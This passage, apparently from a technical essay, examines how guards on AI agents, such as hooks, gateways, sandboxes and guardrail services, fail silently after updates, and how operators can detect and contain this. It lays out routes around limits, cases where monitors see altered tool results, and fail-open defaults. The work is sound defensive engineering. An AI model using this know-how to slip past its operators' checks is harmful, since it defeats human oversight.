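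The promise could also be fairly small. A vendor could redesign its agent freely and still keep a dozen event names, the rules for matching tools and the meaning of "deny". MCP's maintainers settled on twelve months, and some were reluctant to commit to longer in such a fast-moving field. This suggests that at least some vendors would accept a limited promise.

A promise to keep interfaces stable would have helped with only some of the failures recorded in 2025 and 2026. It would have covered deliberate changes such as Claude Code's new matching rules, the Agent SDK's changed default and the log event that Anthropic withdrew after six days. It wouldn't have stopped Cursor from accidentally putting an invisible character in front of a hook's input. Anthropic also accidentally shipped the renaming of the `Task` tool in a patch release, even though it already regarded that as a breaking change.

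A written interface makes such accidents easier to catch, because the vendor can test each release against it. According to Nwodo and Garg, MCP's maintainers now require a matching test before they finalize a change to the standard. An agent vendor could do the same for hooks. A test that fails if `Task` disappears from an event would catch the mistake before any operator installs the release.

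## The case for enforcing limits outside the agent framework

A framework's hooks run only when the vendor's code calls them, so even if the vendor tests them thoroughly, one bad release can disable every guard that relies on them. Some engineers conclude that the most important limits shouldn't depend on the framework at all.

Suppose a company's agent answers customers' emails and looks up their records in a database, but must never delete a record. The operator could write a hook that blocks the tool `delete_record`, or a stricter hook that allows only the tools on a list. Or the operator could give the agent a database account without permission to delete. The table shows how each limit would fare after three plausible updates to the framework.

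| Update | Hook that blocks `delete_record` | Hook that allows only listed tools | Database account that can't delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's name changes to `remove_record` | The agent can delete records | The hook blocks the call | The database refuses |
| The framework stops calling hooks | The agent can delete records | The agent can delete records | The database refuses |
| A new shell tool, which hooks don't cover, can reach the database | The agent can delete records | The agent can delete records | The database refuses |

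The database account's limits hold in every row because the database enforces them, and updating the agent doesn't change the database. The last row assumes that the shell has no access to the password of a more powerful account on the same machine. The operator can also upgrade the agent and the database separately. With a hook, a single release can replace both the agent's code and the code that calls the guard.

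Design gaps unrelated to updates are another reason to enforce limits outside the agent framework. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found such a gap in six widely used frameworks, where controls for pausing and stopping agents did not always hold.

### Complete mediation

A check achieves complete mediation if every action has to pass it before taking effect. The idea comes from operating-system security, where a component called a reference monitor checks every access, and the programs it controls can't alter it. Zou and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents in their AgentKernel design. They point out that mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps another route to the same resource, such as a leftover credential or a direct connection to a tool.

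Routes around a limit are easy to overlook. Suppose the operator wants the email agent to write only to colleagues during its trial, and sets the company's mail server to refuse its messages to outside addresses. The agent can still write to anyone if it can open a webmail site or finds a key for a commercial email service in a settings file. To close those routes, the operator adds a network rule that lets the agent reach only the mail server, the database and the model.

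The network rule also makes some failures easier to notice. If a new version of the framework sends email through its vendor's own service, the connection fails, the agent's emails stop arriving and somebody investigates, whereas without the rule the messages would go out unchecked. A gateway on its own gives much less protection, since the usual gateway setup checks only one of the 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues identified.

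Zou and colleagues assume in their security argument that the operator has closed every other route. They acknowledge that this is difficult in companies whose agents already hold credentials, and suggest automating the search for open files and connections that bypass the checks.

### What each position can see

A check outside the framework sees only what passes its own position.

| Position | What it can check | What it can't see |
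|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between the framework and the model | Prompts, replies and the tool calls that the model proposes | What the framework and its tools then do |
| Tool gateway, between the framework and remote tool servers | The name, arguments and result of each remote call | Shell commands and local tools |
| Sandbox or kernel rule | Files, programs and network connections on the agent's machine | The reason for an action, or its effect on another company's server |
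| Network rule | The destination of each connection | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Permissions at the database or other service | The account and the operation it requests | The instruction that led to the request |

Zou and colleagues argue that an operator needs to check both the meaning of an agent's actions and the system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. A check that reads only a tool's name and arguments might approve a weather lookup and miss that the tool's code also starts a second program to read the user's private keys. A sandbox can stop that program, but it can't distinguish a file the agent writes at the user's request from one it writes because a web page tricked it, since the system calls are the same.

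AgentKernel would combine the two. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel would work out which files and network addresses the call needs and load that list into the operating system's kernel. Any program the tool started would inherit the list, and AgentKernel would pause a program that tried to reach anything not on it. This relies on eBPF, a Linux feature with limited support on macOS and Windows.

Simpler sandboxes already exist, but operators often have to turn them on. Sophos gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tool calls in a separate container for each session. A separate tool, nono, applies a list of permitted resources when an agent starts and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. An operator who relies on a sandbox should enable it explicitly, even if it is on by default, because an update can change the default.

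### Checks inside the agent's process

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library released in April 2026, instead runs its checks alongside the agent, comparing each tool call with the operator's rules before the tool runs. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit adds these controls "in the same process" as the agent and attaches to extension points that frameworks already have, such as LangChain's callback handlers and CrewAI's task decorators, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents.

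One advantage is speed. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* puts rule evaluation at under 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 10 milliseconds for a network round trip in a distributed deployment. Few operators would notice the difference, because a model often takes seconds to respond.

A better reason is that an action's risk can depend on context. Microsoft gives the example of a token that lets an agent post to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is fine, but the token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A check that runs alongside the agent can take that document into account, while a network rule can detect only another connection to Slack.

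Microsoft also wants companies to write their rules once and keep them when they change frameworks. Its Agent Control Specification (ACS), a newer part of the toolkit, puts the rules in a file called a manifest. The agent's software can request a verdict at eight points, from startup to shutdown. In Microsoft's example, a manifest bars an agent from emailing outside recipients, and Python and Node programs that use it both receive the verdict "deny."

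Keeping the rules outside the agent framework protects them from a change of framework, but the connection to the framework can still break. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) explains that ACS returns a verdict and the host software has to enforce it. If ACS encounters an error, it returns "deny", but if an update removes the call to ACS, there is no error and no verdict.

ACS also depends on the data it receives. It keeps no memory between calls, so the host must supply everything relevant each time, including labels that mark documents as confidential. If an update caused the host to omit those labels, a rule that blocked only labeled documents would let the Slack message through, while a rule that required every document to have a label would block it.

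Microsoft acknowledges other ways the toolkit can run without protecting anything. If a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action, while the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a tool registered under an unexpected name escapes any rule that relies on its usual name. For both problems, Microsoft recommends strict mode, which blocks whatever the rules don't expressly allow. In strict mode, renaming a tool stops the agent's work instead of letting the tool bypass its rule, so somebody is likely to notice.

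Strict mode doesn't fix every naming problem. In May 2026 the toolkit identified agents by strings that began with `did:mesh:` in Python and .NET, but with `did:agentmesh:` in TypeScript, Rust and Go. Microsoft planned to use the longer prefix everywhere from version 4.0. After that change, a rule denying an action to `did:mesh:*` would no longer match Python agents, so any broader rule allowing the action would take effect.

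### The argument for a separate process

Zou and colleagues object to Microsoft's design because any code running in the agent's process could alter the rules in memory, skip the check or call a tool directly. In AgentKernel, the agent would reach its model, tools and stored data only through three adapters controlled by a separate security kernel. This kernel would also hold the agent's private signing key, so the agent couldn't approve its own requests.

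AgentKernel would combine permissions from several sources by keeping only what they all allow:

*S*<sub>eff</sub> = *S*<sub>dev</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ops</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ctx</sub>

Here *S*<sub>dev</sub> is what the developer allows, *S*<sub>ops</sub> is what the operator allows and *S*<sub>ctx</sub> is what the current situation allows. If the developer allows an agent to read, edit and delete records, the operator allows it to read and edit, and the current task requires only reading, the agent can only read.

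This rule helps after a faulty update only if the software treats a missing set of permissions as empty. The agent can then do nothing, and the operator finds out. If the software treats a missing set as unrestricted, the agent gains whatever the remaining sets allow. Zou and colleagues specify that permissions are denied by default, and add a signed upper limit that no later policy can exceed.

The objection to running a guard in the same process as the agent is mainly that attackers might deliberately tamper with the guard. Ordinary updates involve no deliberate tampering. They cause silent failures when actions can go ahead without the guard's check, and running the guard in a separate process doesn't guarantee that those actions will be blocked.

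*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), on a Microsoft blog, describes running the toolkit's policy engine as a sidecar, a second container beside the agent's. The agent can't alter the sidecar's memory. But if the framework has to query the sidecar before each tool call, an update can still remove the query. If only the sidecar holds the credentials for those tools, the agent can't use them without it.

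Zou and colleagues accept a version of this point. They say AgentKernel could run as a library inside an application, provided the agent has no other route to its resources. This weakens their contrast with Microsoft, because they would have to explain how such a library prevents the tampering they warn about.

The two sides also agree on layering controls. Microsoft calls its toolkit application-layer middleware and recommends containers and network rules beneath it. Zou and colleagues suggest running Microsoft's rules on top of AgentKernel. Operators can install Microsoft's toolkit today, but AgentKernel is still a design, and Zou and colleagues have not yet measured its speed or security under realistic workloads.

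### Gateways have to keep up with new formats

A gateway can intercept every request, but it can check only the formats it has code to read. According to LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints*, a developer writes a handler for each endpoint (an address that accepts one kind of request). The handler finds the text, passes it to the guardrail and puts any edited text back. It needs a separate function for replies because they have a different structure. The developer then registers the handler for that endpoint.

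A new endpoint therefore has no guardrail support until someone adds it. LiteLLM's guide is also for developers adding guardrails to an existing endpoint that lacks them.

The guide's sample handler for requests begins by looking for a field called `messages`:

```python
messages = data.get("messages")
if messages is None:
    return data
```

If the field is missing, the handler returns the request without calling the guardrail. That is reasonable for a request with no text. But if a new format moves the text to another field and nobody updates the handler, the gateway has the same problem as the guardrail Liao described. A safer handler would reject any request whose format it didn't recognize.

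Even a supported endpoint may not send a guardrail all the data it has to check. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes how to connect an outside guardrail service to the gateway, but the service receives tool calls from only three endpoints: OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses, and Anthropic's Messages. Pass-through endpoints, which forward requests in a provider's own format, are a more likely gap than endpoints such as speech and image generation, which rarely involve tool calls. A guardrail that checks the `tool_calls` field for dangerous commands would miss any sent through a pass-through endpoint.

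By default, LiteLLM blocks requests if the outside guardrail service is unreachable or returns an error, but it lets a request through if the service approves incomplete data. LiteLLM can also send its version number with each check, which the service could use to alert its operator whenever the version changes.

An operator who installs Claude Code's gateway for better control may lose an existing Amazon Bedrock guardrail, because the gateway doesn't forward the header that names it. The startup warning that Anthropic added in November makes the loss easier to spot, and the operator can restore the guardrail by naming it in the gateway's own connection to Bedrock.

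Gateways also have breaking changes. agentgateway's *Release notes* list one in version 1.6, where a command that imports model prices began using a different source by default. This change doesn't affect a guard, but a gateway's developers can change a security default in the same way. Protocol changes affect gateways too. For example, MCP's July 2026 revision removed session IDs, which some gateways might use to count calls.

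Moving a check from a hook to a gateway makes an operator depend less on one framework's internal code and more on message formats. A company with six frameworks would probably find one gateway easier to maintain than six sets of hooks. But a gateway could easily create more dependencies than it removes if a company has only one framework and one simple hook.

### What a framework changes before a monitor reads it

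A gateway's position relative to the framework also determines which version of a tool result it inspects. A tool gateway receives the result as the server sent it, while a model gateway receives the version the framework prepared for the model. A monitor inside the agent may also receive the prepared version.

In October 2026, Patodiya examined what changes between those two points, using the 18 prepared tool results and four frameworks described earlier. Fourteen of the results tested three main requirements: structured data had to keep its own field, errors had to keep an explicit marker, and rich content like images and embedded files had to keep details such as its type, source and order.

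In 13 of the 14 cases, at least one framework met the requirement and at least one didn't. The exception was ordinary text, which all four frameworks preserved. The 13 differences are not necessarily separate bugs. The table gives the number of cases in which each framework met the requirement in the data it prepared for the model.

| Framework | Structured data, out of 4 | Rich content, out of 8 |
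|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 8 |
| LangChain | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |

Google's framework also passed both error cases. OpenAI's framework passed only one structured-data case, in which the result contained no structured data. It may handle rich content better in practice than its score indicates, because it often kept the information and added blank optional fields. If a monitor treats blank fields the same as absent ones, that score rises to seven out of eight. LangChain's adapter failed outright on one audio file, so that result never reached the model's side.

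One server result contained a text file and the file's address. Microsoft's framework passed on the text but dropped the address and the marker that identified the text as a file. A monitor that flags files from unapproved addresses could check the address in the raw message, but it would receive only harmless-looking text from the framework.

A tool's error status can be lost in a similar way. OpenAI's framework kept it in data for the application but left it out of what it sent to the model. An operator might count failed tool calls at a model gateway to detect an agent trying one forbidden file after another. If the count relied on that status, it would stay at zero, though a tool gateway could still count the errors.

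A tool gateway that reads the raw message can still misjudge what the model receives. In one prepared result, the structured field contained the decision "deny" while the text contained "allow". With OpenAI's default settings, the model would receive "allow", but a gateway that read only the structured field would record "deny". The gateway could avoid this by rejecting any message whose structured field and text disagree.

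Searching the text for missing data helps but also introduces errors. Patodiya tested this on 96 recorded outputs, comparing a reader that used only the structured field with one that also tried to interpret text as data.

| Result over 96 outputs | Structured field only | Structured field or text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, including correctly finding nothing | 49 | 74 |
| Wrong value | 0 | 5 |
| Value found where the server had sent none | 2 | 9 |

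The remaining outputs were missing, ambiguous or unreadable. Checking that messages have a valid format is no substitute, because a simple validity check detected none of 36 planted changes in meaning.

The study's designed cases don't show how often such changes occur in production systems. Because the study compares different frameworks rather than old and new versions of the same one, it also doesn't show how often updates cause them. It still gives operators reason to test for them after an update.

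A tool gateway's format can also change. An August 2026 proposal to MCP's maintainers would replace the text and structured fields with versions negotiated for different audiences. The proposal was still open in mid-September. If the maintainers adopted it, a gateway that compares the two fields would need new code.

### Which limits age slowly

Fewer updates can defeat a check that depends less on the details of an agent's messages. The table ranks common limits by how much they depend on those details. Nobody appears to have measured how long each limit keeps working in real agent systems, so the ranking is inferred from how the checks work.

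| Limit | What the check must recognize | A change that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| What an account may do | The account and the operation | Someone grants the account more rights |
| Which files an agent may open | File paths and user accounts | Someone moves a protected file to an open folder |
| Which network addresses it may reach | The destination | An approved site adds a way to forward data elsewhere |
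| Which tools it may call, and how | Tool names, arguments and message formats | An update renames a tool or moves a field |
| Whether content is confidential | Every relevant message format, and the meaning of the text | A new format hides some of the text |
| Whether an action fits the user's intent | The conversation, earlier actions and their meaning | The framework stops supplying part of the history |

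The limits in the first three rows should degrade slowly, though they still need maintenance. A sandbox can stop loading after a change to the host machine, and an administrator can loosen a permission by mistake. But a new version of an agent framework can't normally grant itself extra rights in a company's database.

A rule that lists what is allowed (an allowlist) also tends to make unexpected changes more visible than one that lists what is forbidden. Suppose the email agent's network rule allows only `mail.example.com`, and the company moves its mail server to a new address. The agent can no longer send email, and its operator finds out. If the rule instead blocked a list of known webmail sites, the agent could use any new site that nobody had added to the list.

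These simpler limits can make only coarse distinctions. Microsoft describes an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post to Slack. Together, these permissions let the agent publish the customer list. A network rule could block Slack altogether, but it couldn't block customer data while allowing meeting summaries. That requires checking the content of messages, or at least keeping a record of what the agent has read.

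The email agent's operator can set the firmest rules where enforcing them requires the least information. The database blocks deletions, the mail server blocks messages to outside recipients, and the network rule blocks other mail services. None of these limits can stop the agent from sending one customer's medical details to the wrong colleague. The operator still needs a content check for that, and must retest it whenever the framework, the gateway or the message format changes.

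## The case for testing safety layers while they run

Operators can't always retest a content check after every change, because they don't always know when something has changed. An agent can update itself, and a guard can stop working for reasons unrelated to a release, such as someone moving a project to another folder. Some engineers therefore treat every safety layer as unproven unless it has recently blocked or reported something it should have.

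Version pins, upgrade tests and stable interfaces each prevent some failures, but none prevents all. A test on the running system can catch a failure even if nobody predicted its cause. If the agent can delete a file it must never delete, the guard isn't working, whether because an update renamed a tool or for a reason nobody had thought of.

### Eleven hooks and a space in a folder name

*Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* summarizes issue 81458 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, about a session in which eleven hooks failed to run, 6,865 times in total. Staff at Aident, which sells tools for agents, wrote the summary under the pen name Mercer.

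The hooks' settings gave the path to each script without quotation marks, and the project's folder had a space in its name. If the folder were `/home/ana/my project`, the shell would split the path at the space and try to run `/home/ana/my`. No such program exists, so the shell would return exit code 127. By default, Claude Code treats 127 like exit code 1 and lets the tool call proceed.

A failure like this is hard to find by inspection. Claude Code's `/hooks` menu still lists the hook, because the menu shows what the operator configured. The script also works when the operator runs it by hand with a properly quoted path.

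The 6,865 figure is the number of missed hook runs, and several hooks can check the same tool call. If all eleven hooks had applied to every call, the session would have contained about 624 calls. Trying one forbidden action at the start would have exposed the problem before any of those calls. Pinning the Claude Code version wouldn't have helped, because a folder name caused the failure.

### Known-bad tests at startup and on a schedule

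The two tests used to check an upgrade, one that tries a permitted action and one that tries a forbidden action, can also check a running system. A script runs them before the agent receives any work and stops the agent from starting if the permitted action fails or the forbidden one succeeds. It then repeats them on a schedule, perhaps every hour, and pauses the agent if either gives the wrong result.

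Anthropic suggests a simple version of this test in its guide to hooks. After setting up a hook to protect `.env`, a file that holds passwords, the operator asks Claude to add a comment to the file and checks that Claude Code blocks the edit. A scheduled test should send the tool call directly, as an upgrade test does, instead of asking Claude to make it.

Mercer recommends testing with a harmless word that the operator has programmed the guard to recognize. This is safe, and it shows that the guard starts, reads the command and can block it. But it tests a rule that no real action uses, so the guard could block the test word and still let `rm -rf` through. Attempting a real deletion on a decoy file is a better test.

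LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes a setting, `mock_response`, that makes the gateway return a prepared reply instead of calling a model, so the operator can run hundreds of tests without paying for model output. Some tests should still use a real model, because a prepared reply won't reveal a change in the provider's format.

The test also has to resemble real traffic. In one of LiteLLM's sample configurations, a guardrail logs requests from Claude's command-line tool without blocking them, but can block requests from other programs. If an hourly test script used a different name, the guardrail would block its forbidden request every time, while forbidden requests from an agent using Claude's tool would go through.

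It also matters where the forbidden text appears. LiteLLM reports a test of version 1.110.3 with Lakera, an outside guardrail service. When the forbidden text appeared only in a field called `instructions`, the request reached the model provider. An operator who tested the same text in an ordinary user message could have seen the guardrail block it and concluded that everything worked.

A test should check whether forbidden text reached the user, not just whether an error appeared. Fiddler, a company that sells guardrails for LiteLLM, explains that by default a check on a streamed reply finishes after the user has received the text. The user gets the whole forbidden reply and then an error, so a test that looks only for the error would pass.

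### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a safety layer sends at fixed intervals to a separate monitoring service. If the layer normally sends one every minute and the service receives nothing for three minutes, it raises an alarm. The service should run on a different machine, because a crash that stops the safety layer could also stop a service on the same machine.

A heartbeat lets an operator distinguish a monitor that has found nothing from one that has crashed. But a heartbeat on a timer shows only that the layer's program is running. If an update stops the framework from calling a guardrail service, the idle service can keep sending heartbeats. An ordinary Claude Code hook can't send regular heartbeats, because its script runs for one event and then exits.

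A better design sends the heartbeat only after the guard passes a test with a known-bad input. The heartbeat then stops if either the guard or the scheduler that runs the tests fails.

### Matching tool calls against decisions

The operator can also count the agent's actions and the guard's decisions in separate logs and compare the totals. Suppose a database log shows that an agent deleted 412 temporary records in an hour, but the guard approved only 405 deletions. Seven deletions went ahead without approval, and the operator can look them up.

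Matching individual calls across logs is better than comparing totals. Claude Code gives each tool call an ID and includes it in the data it sends to a hook. If the guard's log shows that the guard denied a call, and a tool's log shows that the same call succeeded, the framework did not enforce the denial.

Claude Code's own telemetry can supply the count of finished tool calls. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, Claude Code sends an event called `claude_code.tool_result` when a tool finishes. But if the count of the guard's decisions also comes from Claude Code's telemetry, one faulty release could reduce both counts to zero, and they would still match. A count from the database or tool server is more independent.

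Some differences are harmless. According to Anthropic, calls to a tool named `EndConversation` skip the hooks that run before and after other tools. The operator has to list such exceptions, or the alarm will go off whenever an agent ends a conversation.

### Receipts

A receipt is attached to a request or reply and lists the checks that a gateway has applied. LiteLLM, for example, adds an `x-litellm-applied-guardrails` header to its replies. A program that expects a guardrail named `pii-guard` can reject any reply whose header doesn't list it. If the guardrail was meant to keep private data from the model, rejecting the reply is too late for that request, but the program can stop before sending another.

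LiteLLM can also return a fuller record with each guardrail's name, status and running time. An empty list means no guardrail ran. The program has to request it by setting `include_guardrail_response` to `true`, and LiteLLM treats `"true"` in quotation marks as off. Streamed replies don't contain the record.

Receipts can expose mistakes in the configuration. Since version 1.111.0, LiteLLM has rejected unknown guardrail names when an administrator attaches them to a key, which catches misspellings. However, a key can keep the name of a guardrail that someone has since deleted. The name would still appear in the key's settings, but not in the receipts.

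A receipt shows that a guardrail ran, but the guardrail might have examined an empty field. Detailed receipts can also leak data. In March 2026, a flaw exposed API keys in LiteLLM's logs because, as LiteLLM explains, the gateway records the results of custom guardrails. LiteLLM now hides matched text in the records it returns to users.

The table compares the four methods against the ways a safety layer can fail. It assumes that heartbeats run on a timer and that the operator matches individual calls.

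| Failure | Known-bad test | Heartbeat | Matching calls and decisions | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer never loads | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The framework never calls the layer | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The layer can't read its input | Catches it if the test uses the real format | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| The framework ignores the decision | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Usually misses it |
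| An action takes another route | Catches it only on routes the operator tests | Misses it | Catches it if the count comes from the database or service | Catches it only if the service refuses requests without a receipt |

Known-bad tests do best overall, but they cover only the actions an operator has thought of. Call matching covers every real action and can reveal a route nobody knew about. An operator who can run only two of these methods should probably choose these two.

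### How often to test

Suppose silent failures happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, and the operator tests the guard every *T* days. A failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half an interval, or *T*/2 days, before a test finds it. The share of time that the agent is unprotected is therefore about

*rT*/2.

Engineers use the same formula for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which can fail unnoticed because they rarely have to act. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the formula from IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems.

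The table uses invented numbers. The guard fails once every 180 days on average, and the agent attempts a forbidden action once every ten weeks.

| Time between tests | Share of time unprotected | Average time between forbidden actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8.3% | 2.3 years |
| 7 days | 1.9% | 9.9 years |
| 1 day | 0.28% | 69 years |

The formula is an approximation for small values of *rT*. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define the exact quantity as the probability that the equipment has already failed, averaged over the interval between tests. For failures at a constant rate this works out as

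1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*),

which gives 7.9% for monthly tests instead of 8.3%.

HSE recommends the formula only for equipment that has to act no more than once a year. Tests are meant to find a failure before an emergency occurs, so the rate of emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. In the example above, that product is 0.43 with monthly tests and 0.014 with daily ones. Monthly testing is too infrequent because the agent has about a 35% chance of attempting something forbidden between tests.

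The figures also assume that a broken guard is fixed as soon as a test detects it. If the fix takes two days and the agent keeps working, each failure lasts an average of two and a half days under daily testing, and the unprotected share rises fivefold to 1.4%. Pausing the agent as soon as a test fails avoids this increase.

A more doubtful assumption is that the test is perfect. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, explain that a perfect test happens under the same conditions as a real demand and finds every hidden failure. They admit that this isn't realistic. If a frequent test finds only a fraction *c* of failures, and a full inspection every *L* days finds the rest, the unprotected share becomes about

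*c* × *rT*/2 + (1 − *c*) × *rL*/2.

Suppose a guard still fails once every 180 days. Its daily tests find 80% of failures, and an engineer inspects all routes and message formats every 180 days.

| Tests | Failures that the tests find | Share of time unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 10.2% |
| Hourly | 80% | 10.0% |
| Daily | 95% | 2.8% |

Testing 24 times as often barely helps, because nearly all the unprotected time comes from failures that the test can't find. Adding tests for more routes helps much more. HSE shows the same effect with a valve that engineers can fully test only every four years. Partial tests every three months cut its average chance of failing when needed from 3.2% to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 1.4%.

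The comparison with valves has limits. The measure in IEC 61508 covers random hardware failures, according to *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), and software doesn't wear out. A guard usually fails because something around it has changed, so failures cluster around updates and new configurations. Operators should run the tests after every change they know about, and also on a schedule to catch failures caused by other changes.

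The rate *r* is also the least certain number in the calculation. Mercer mentions a Reddit post in which a plugin lost about 45% of its activations to silent failures, but warns against generalizing from it. An operator can still use the formula by choosing a pessimistic rate and checking whether the result is acceptable.

### Failing closed between tests

Even hourly tests leave a broken guard in place for half an hour on average. If the framework can detect that a guard has failed, it can fail closed, stopping the agent's next action.

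Anthropic added the `onFailure` option to Claude Code on October 8, 2026, for hooks that run a command or call a web address, and to the Agent SDK on November 3 for callback hooks. Setting it to `"block"` would have stopped the first tool call in the session whose path contained a space.

The table shows how Claude Code treats several results from a command hook that runs before a tool call on macOS or Linux.

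| Result | Default | With `onFailure` set to `"block"` |
|---|---|---|
| The script exits with code 2 to block the call | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
| The script exits with code 1 | Lets the call proceed | Blocks the call |
| The shell can't find the script and returns code 127 | Lets the call proceed | Blocks the call |
| The script times out | Lets the call proceed | Blocks the call |
| The script reads an empty field and exits with code 0 | Lets the call proceed | Lets the call proceed |

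yurukusa's *7 Common Hook Mistakes* points out that Bash, a common shell, returns exit code 2 when a script contains a syntax error, the same code a guard script uses to block a call. Under the default, a guard script with a syntax error can therefore block every call it should check, while a missing script blocks none.

`onFailure` doesn't cover hooks that get their decision from a tool on an MCP server. If that server isn't connected, the agent's action goes ahead. Operators can check that `onFailure` works by pointing a hook at a missing script and asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`, which Claude Code should block.

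Other agents have had similar gaps. In Cursor 2.5.17, a hook that exited normally but returned invalid JSON let the command run. The hook reported in *beforeShellExecution hook* was meant to block `git push` and include the blocked command in its message. A quotation mark in the command probably broke the JSON, since the suggested fix was to build the message with a tool that handles special characters. A known-bad test using a plain `git push` could have passed even though a longer command with quotation marks would still run. The reply in the thread called failing open the wrong default for security hooks.

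LiteLLM fails closed by default when an outside guardrail service has an error, but operators can change this with two settings. `unreachable_fallback` covers network failures, timeouts and a few server errors. `fail_on_error` covers any error, including a reply that LiteLLM can't read. If an operator sets either one to fail open, LiteLLM continues without the guardrail check when an error covered by that setting occurs. It logs each bypass at its most serious level, so operators can set an alarm on those entries.

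Neither setting helps if the guardrail service doesn't report its own failure. By default, if one of Fiddler's internal checks times out, the service returns an ordinary approval, so LiteLLM receives no error. To prevent this, the operator has to change a third setting, Fiddler's `failure_mode`, to `closed`. A request that passes through several services is protected only if all of them fail closed.

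### The cost of blocking too much

Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a day through a guardrail service that fails on 0.1% of them. The company's gateway will block those ten requests each day if it fails closed, or let them through unchecked if it fails open. If one request in 10,000 contains something the guardrail should stop, failing open will let one of these through about every 1,000 days.

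Many companies would reasonably accept that for a tool that summarizes meetings. They should be more careful with an agent that can transfer money, partly because the calculation assumes that failures are random. An attacker who can overload the guardrail service might be able to choose which requests go unchecked.

Retries reduce failures but make users wait longer. LiteLLM can repeat a check up to five times if it times out or loses its connection. With a five-second timeout and one retry, a request could wait ten seconds before the gateway stops trying.

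Developers tend to narrow guards that interrupt too much work. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a web or shell tool call sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, the company limited the check to one kind of shell command so that other commands and scheduled jobs would no longer wait for an answer.

A similar problem followed an update to LiteLLM. Since version 1.103.0, its guardrails have also scanned system prompts (an application's standing instructions to the model) in requests that use Anthropic's format. Claude Desktop sends a long system prompt with every request, and a strict filter can mistake it for an attack and block a harmless question. LiteLLM offers a setting that exempts system prompts from the scan. This prevents these mistaken blocks, but the guardrail then can't detect anything dangerous in those prompts.

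An operator can reduce this risk by first running a new guard in a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything. After a week, the operator can count how many ordinary requests the guard would have stopped and adjust it before turning on blocking. The operator then has to remember to turn blocking on, and a test that sends a request the guard should block will keep failing until they do.

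Known-bad tests can also raise false alarms. If 1% of tests fail for unrelated reasons, such as a slow network, daily tests will produce about two false alarms for every real failure in the example above, and hourly tests about 43. Repeating each failed test immediately would cut the hourly figure to about one false alarm for every two real failures, if the second test is unlikely to fail for the same unrelated reason.

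### Tests that stop working

A test depends on the same changing software as the safety layer it checks, so an update can break the test too. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's telemetry so that the hook counts recorded after shell commands no longer include two built-in hooks in sessions that run without a user.

Suppose an operator has one hook of their own that logs each command. If the two built-in hooks also ran, the old count was three, so an alarm that expected three would now go off after every command. An alarm that expected at least one hook would now work, but before the update it would have missed a failure of the operator's hook, because the built-in hooks kept the count at two.

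A known-bad test should check why Claude Code blocked an action, because a broken guard that fails closed also blocks it. But the wording of error messages can change between versions. In version 2.1.309, Anthropic changed part of the message that appears when certain hooks fail on Windows, so a test that searched for the old wording would no longer recognize the failure. It's safer to search for a phrase that the operator wrote in the guard's own denial message.

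Renaming a tool can also make a known-bad test pass for the wrong reason, because a call to the old name fails and the decoy file survives. The paired test of a permitted deletion catches this.

Operators can check both the tests and the alarm by disconnecting a guard on purpose, as they would before an upgrade. They can do this every few months in a copy of the system where the agent can do no damage. The copy should pause, and the alarm should reach the person on duty. If nobody gets a message, the alarm has failed silently.

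## How often updates break software without an error

Version pins, staged upgrades and hourly tests all take time. How much time an operator should spend on them depends on how often updates silently disable safety layers, which nobody appears to have measured. Engineers have to estimate the rate from older kinds of software, where researchers have counted broken updates for more than a decade.

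### The case that silent breakage is rare

Skeptics point out that broken software usually produces errors. *BUMP* (2024), a collection of updates that broke Java projects, includes 431 that caused compilation or test failures. Of these, 243 stopped the project from compiling, so a developer would have found the problem before running anything.

They also argue that most changes don't affect most users. A framework might change forty things in one release, but an operator with two hooks relies on perhaps a dozen of its details. Removing a function from a library in the programming language Go can break programs that call it, yet *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found that only 0.6% of such removals affected programs using the library.

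On this view, keeping a hook working is ordinary maintenance. A hook is one more piece of code with a dependency, and software teams have long handled updates with release notes, tests and rollbacks. Skeptics can accept every recorded failure in Claude Code or Cursor and reply that any product with hundreds of changes a month will have some failures. If they are right, an operator needs a lockfile and a few good tests, but not a separate monitoring service.

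Errors are a less reliable warning in safety layers than in other code. Suppose a guard script for Claude Code, written in Python, calls a function that an update has removed from one of its libraries. Python raises an error and the script ends with exit code 1, which by default doesn't block the tool call, so the agent carries on. Python also doesn't look for the missing function until the script reaches that line. If the line runs only when an agent tries to delete something, the error might not occur for months.

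BUMP can't show what share of breakage is loud, because it contains only updates that made a build fail.

### Breaking changes in Java libraries

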